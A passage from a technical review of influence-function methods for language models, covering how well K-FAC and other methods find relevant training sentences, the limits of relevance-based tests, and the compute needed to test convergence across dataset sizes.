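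Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still related to the query. For example, a sentence about a boy who hurt his knee could help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy". In K-FAC's top ten for facts from Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences mentioned only one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both. Some sentences in these groups were among the 22% that were fragments without a finite verb, such as a place and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to score normalisation, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

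The second and third columns of the table show how cleanly the filtering isolated each pattern. If removing the sentences had no effect, random differences between the two models would make the two counts about equal. The counts are far apart for quantifiers, at 69 and 1, but much closer for facts, at 52 and 30 in the 5.6-billion-token collection and 261 and 158 in Wikipedia. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the facts that only the filtered model got right to interference between the possible answers. But they trained each model with a single seed and gave the two models their data in different orders, so some of the facts that the filtered model got wrong may also be due to chance.

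The influence methods did best where the filtering isolated the pattern most cleanly, and worst for reflexive pronouns and facts. Some of the apparent failures may therefore come from queries that never depended on the removed sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter rules for what counts as learned. In almost every setting, precision was higher for queries that depended on the removed sentences than for other queries, although the difference was small for reflexive pronouns and wh-islands.

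This experiment tests relevance, not leave-one-out accuracy. BM25, a keyword search that does not use the model, found reflexive pronouns with 100% precision, but the filter for reflexives also matched words, so the search and the filter used nearly the same criterion. A method that predicted every leave-one-out effect perfectly could still score poorly if the sentences with the largest effects lacked the pattern.

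Methods with similar precision can still rank sentences differently. In a side comparison on 16 queries per pattern, Sindlinger and colleagues applied the same type of curvature correction in several ways. One version's precision was always within 6 percentage points of the best, but its scores for the sentences with the pattern had rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with the other versions' scores.

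### Testing convergence across dataset sizes

Convergence concerns what happens as the training set grows. A direct test would require adding the same example to training sets of increasing size, averaging over seeds, and checking whether the scaled effect approaches the negative of the influence score. Koh and Liang measured removal effects at only one dataset size for each model, as did Li and colleagues in their leave-one-out experiment. Sindlinger and colleagues varied the amount of text, but they measured relevance and used a larger model for the largest training set. Precision was much higher with less text for reflexives and changed only modestly with size for the other patterns.

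*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* describes earlier work as finding influence functions extremely sensitive to increases in model and dataset size. This is weak evidence against convergence, because ImageNet differs from Iris in much more than size. The effect of one example also shrinks as the data grow, so a fixed amount of seed noise lowers the correlation even if the formula becomes more accurate. The film-review experiment by Rubinstein and Hopkins is a cleaner comparison because it changed the amount of data while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Its influence estimates improved with more data, as the theory predicts, but the model was a logistic regression rather than a deep network.

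A version for a deep network would keep the architecture fixed and compare the sizes of the effects as well as their ranks. It would also have to vary the damping. With fixed damping, the scaled effect could converge to a value different from the score, because the damped score approximates the proximal response rather than the effect of retraining.

The 2,550 runs in the GPT2-small experiment took about 980,000 training steps, equal to 11 three-epoch runs on the full WikiText-103 training set. If the noise between paired runs does not shrink as the data grow, doubling the training set requires four times as many seeds for the same precision. Each run also takes twice as many steps, so the total computation rises eightfold. At 8,192 sequences, the experiment would take 512 times as much computation, equivalent to about 5,700 three-epoch runs on the full training set. If the noise instead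 shrinks in proportion to the effect, 50 seeds are enough at every size, and the computation only doubles with each doubling of the data. Measuring the noise at 1,024 and 2,048 sequences would take far fewer runs than the full experiment and give a first indication of which estimate is closer.
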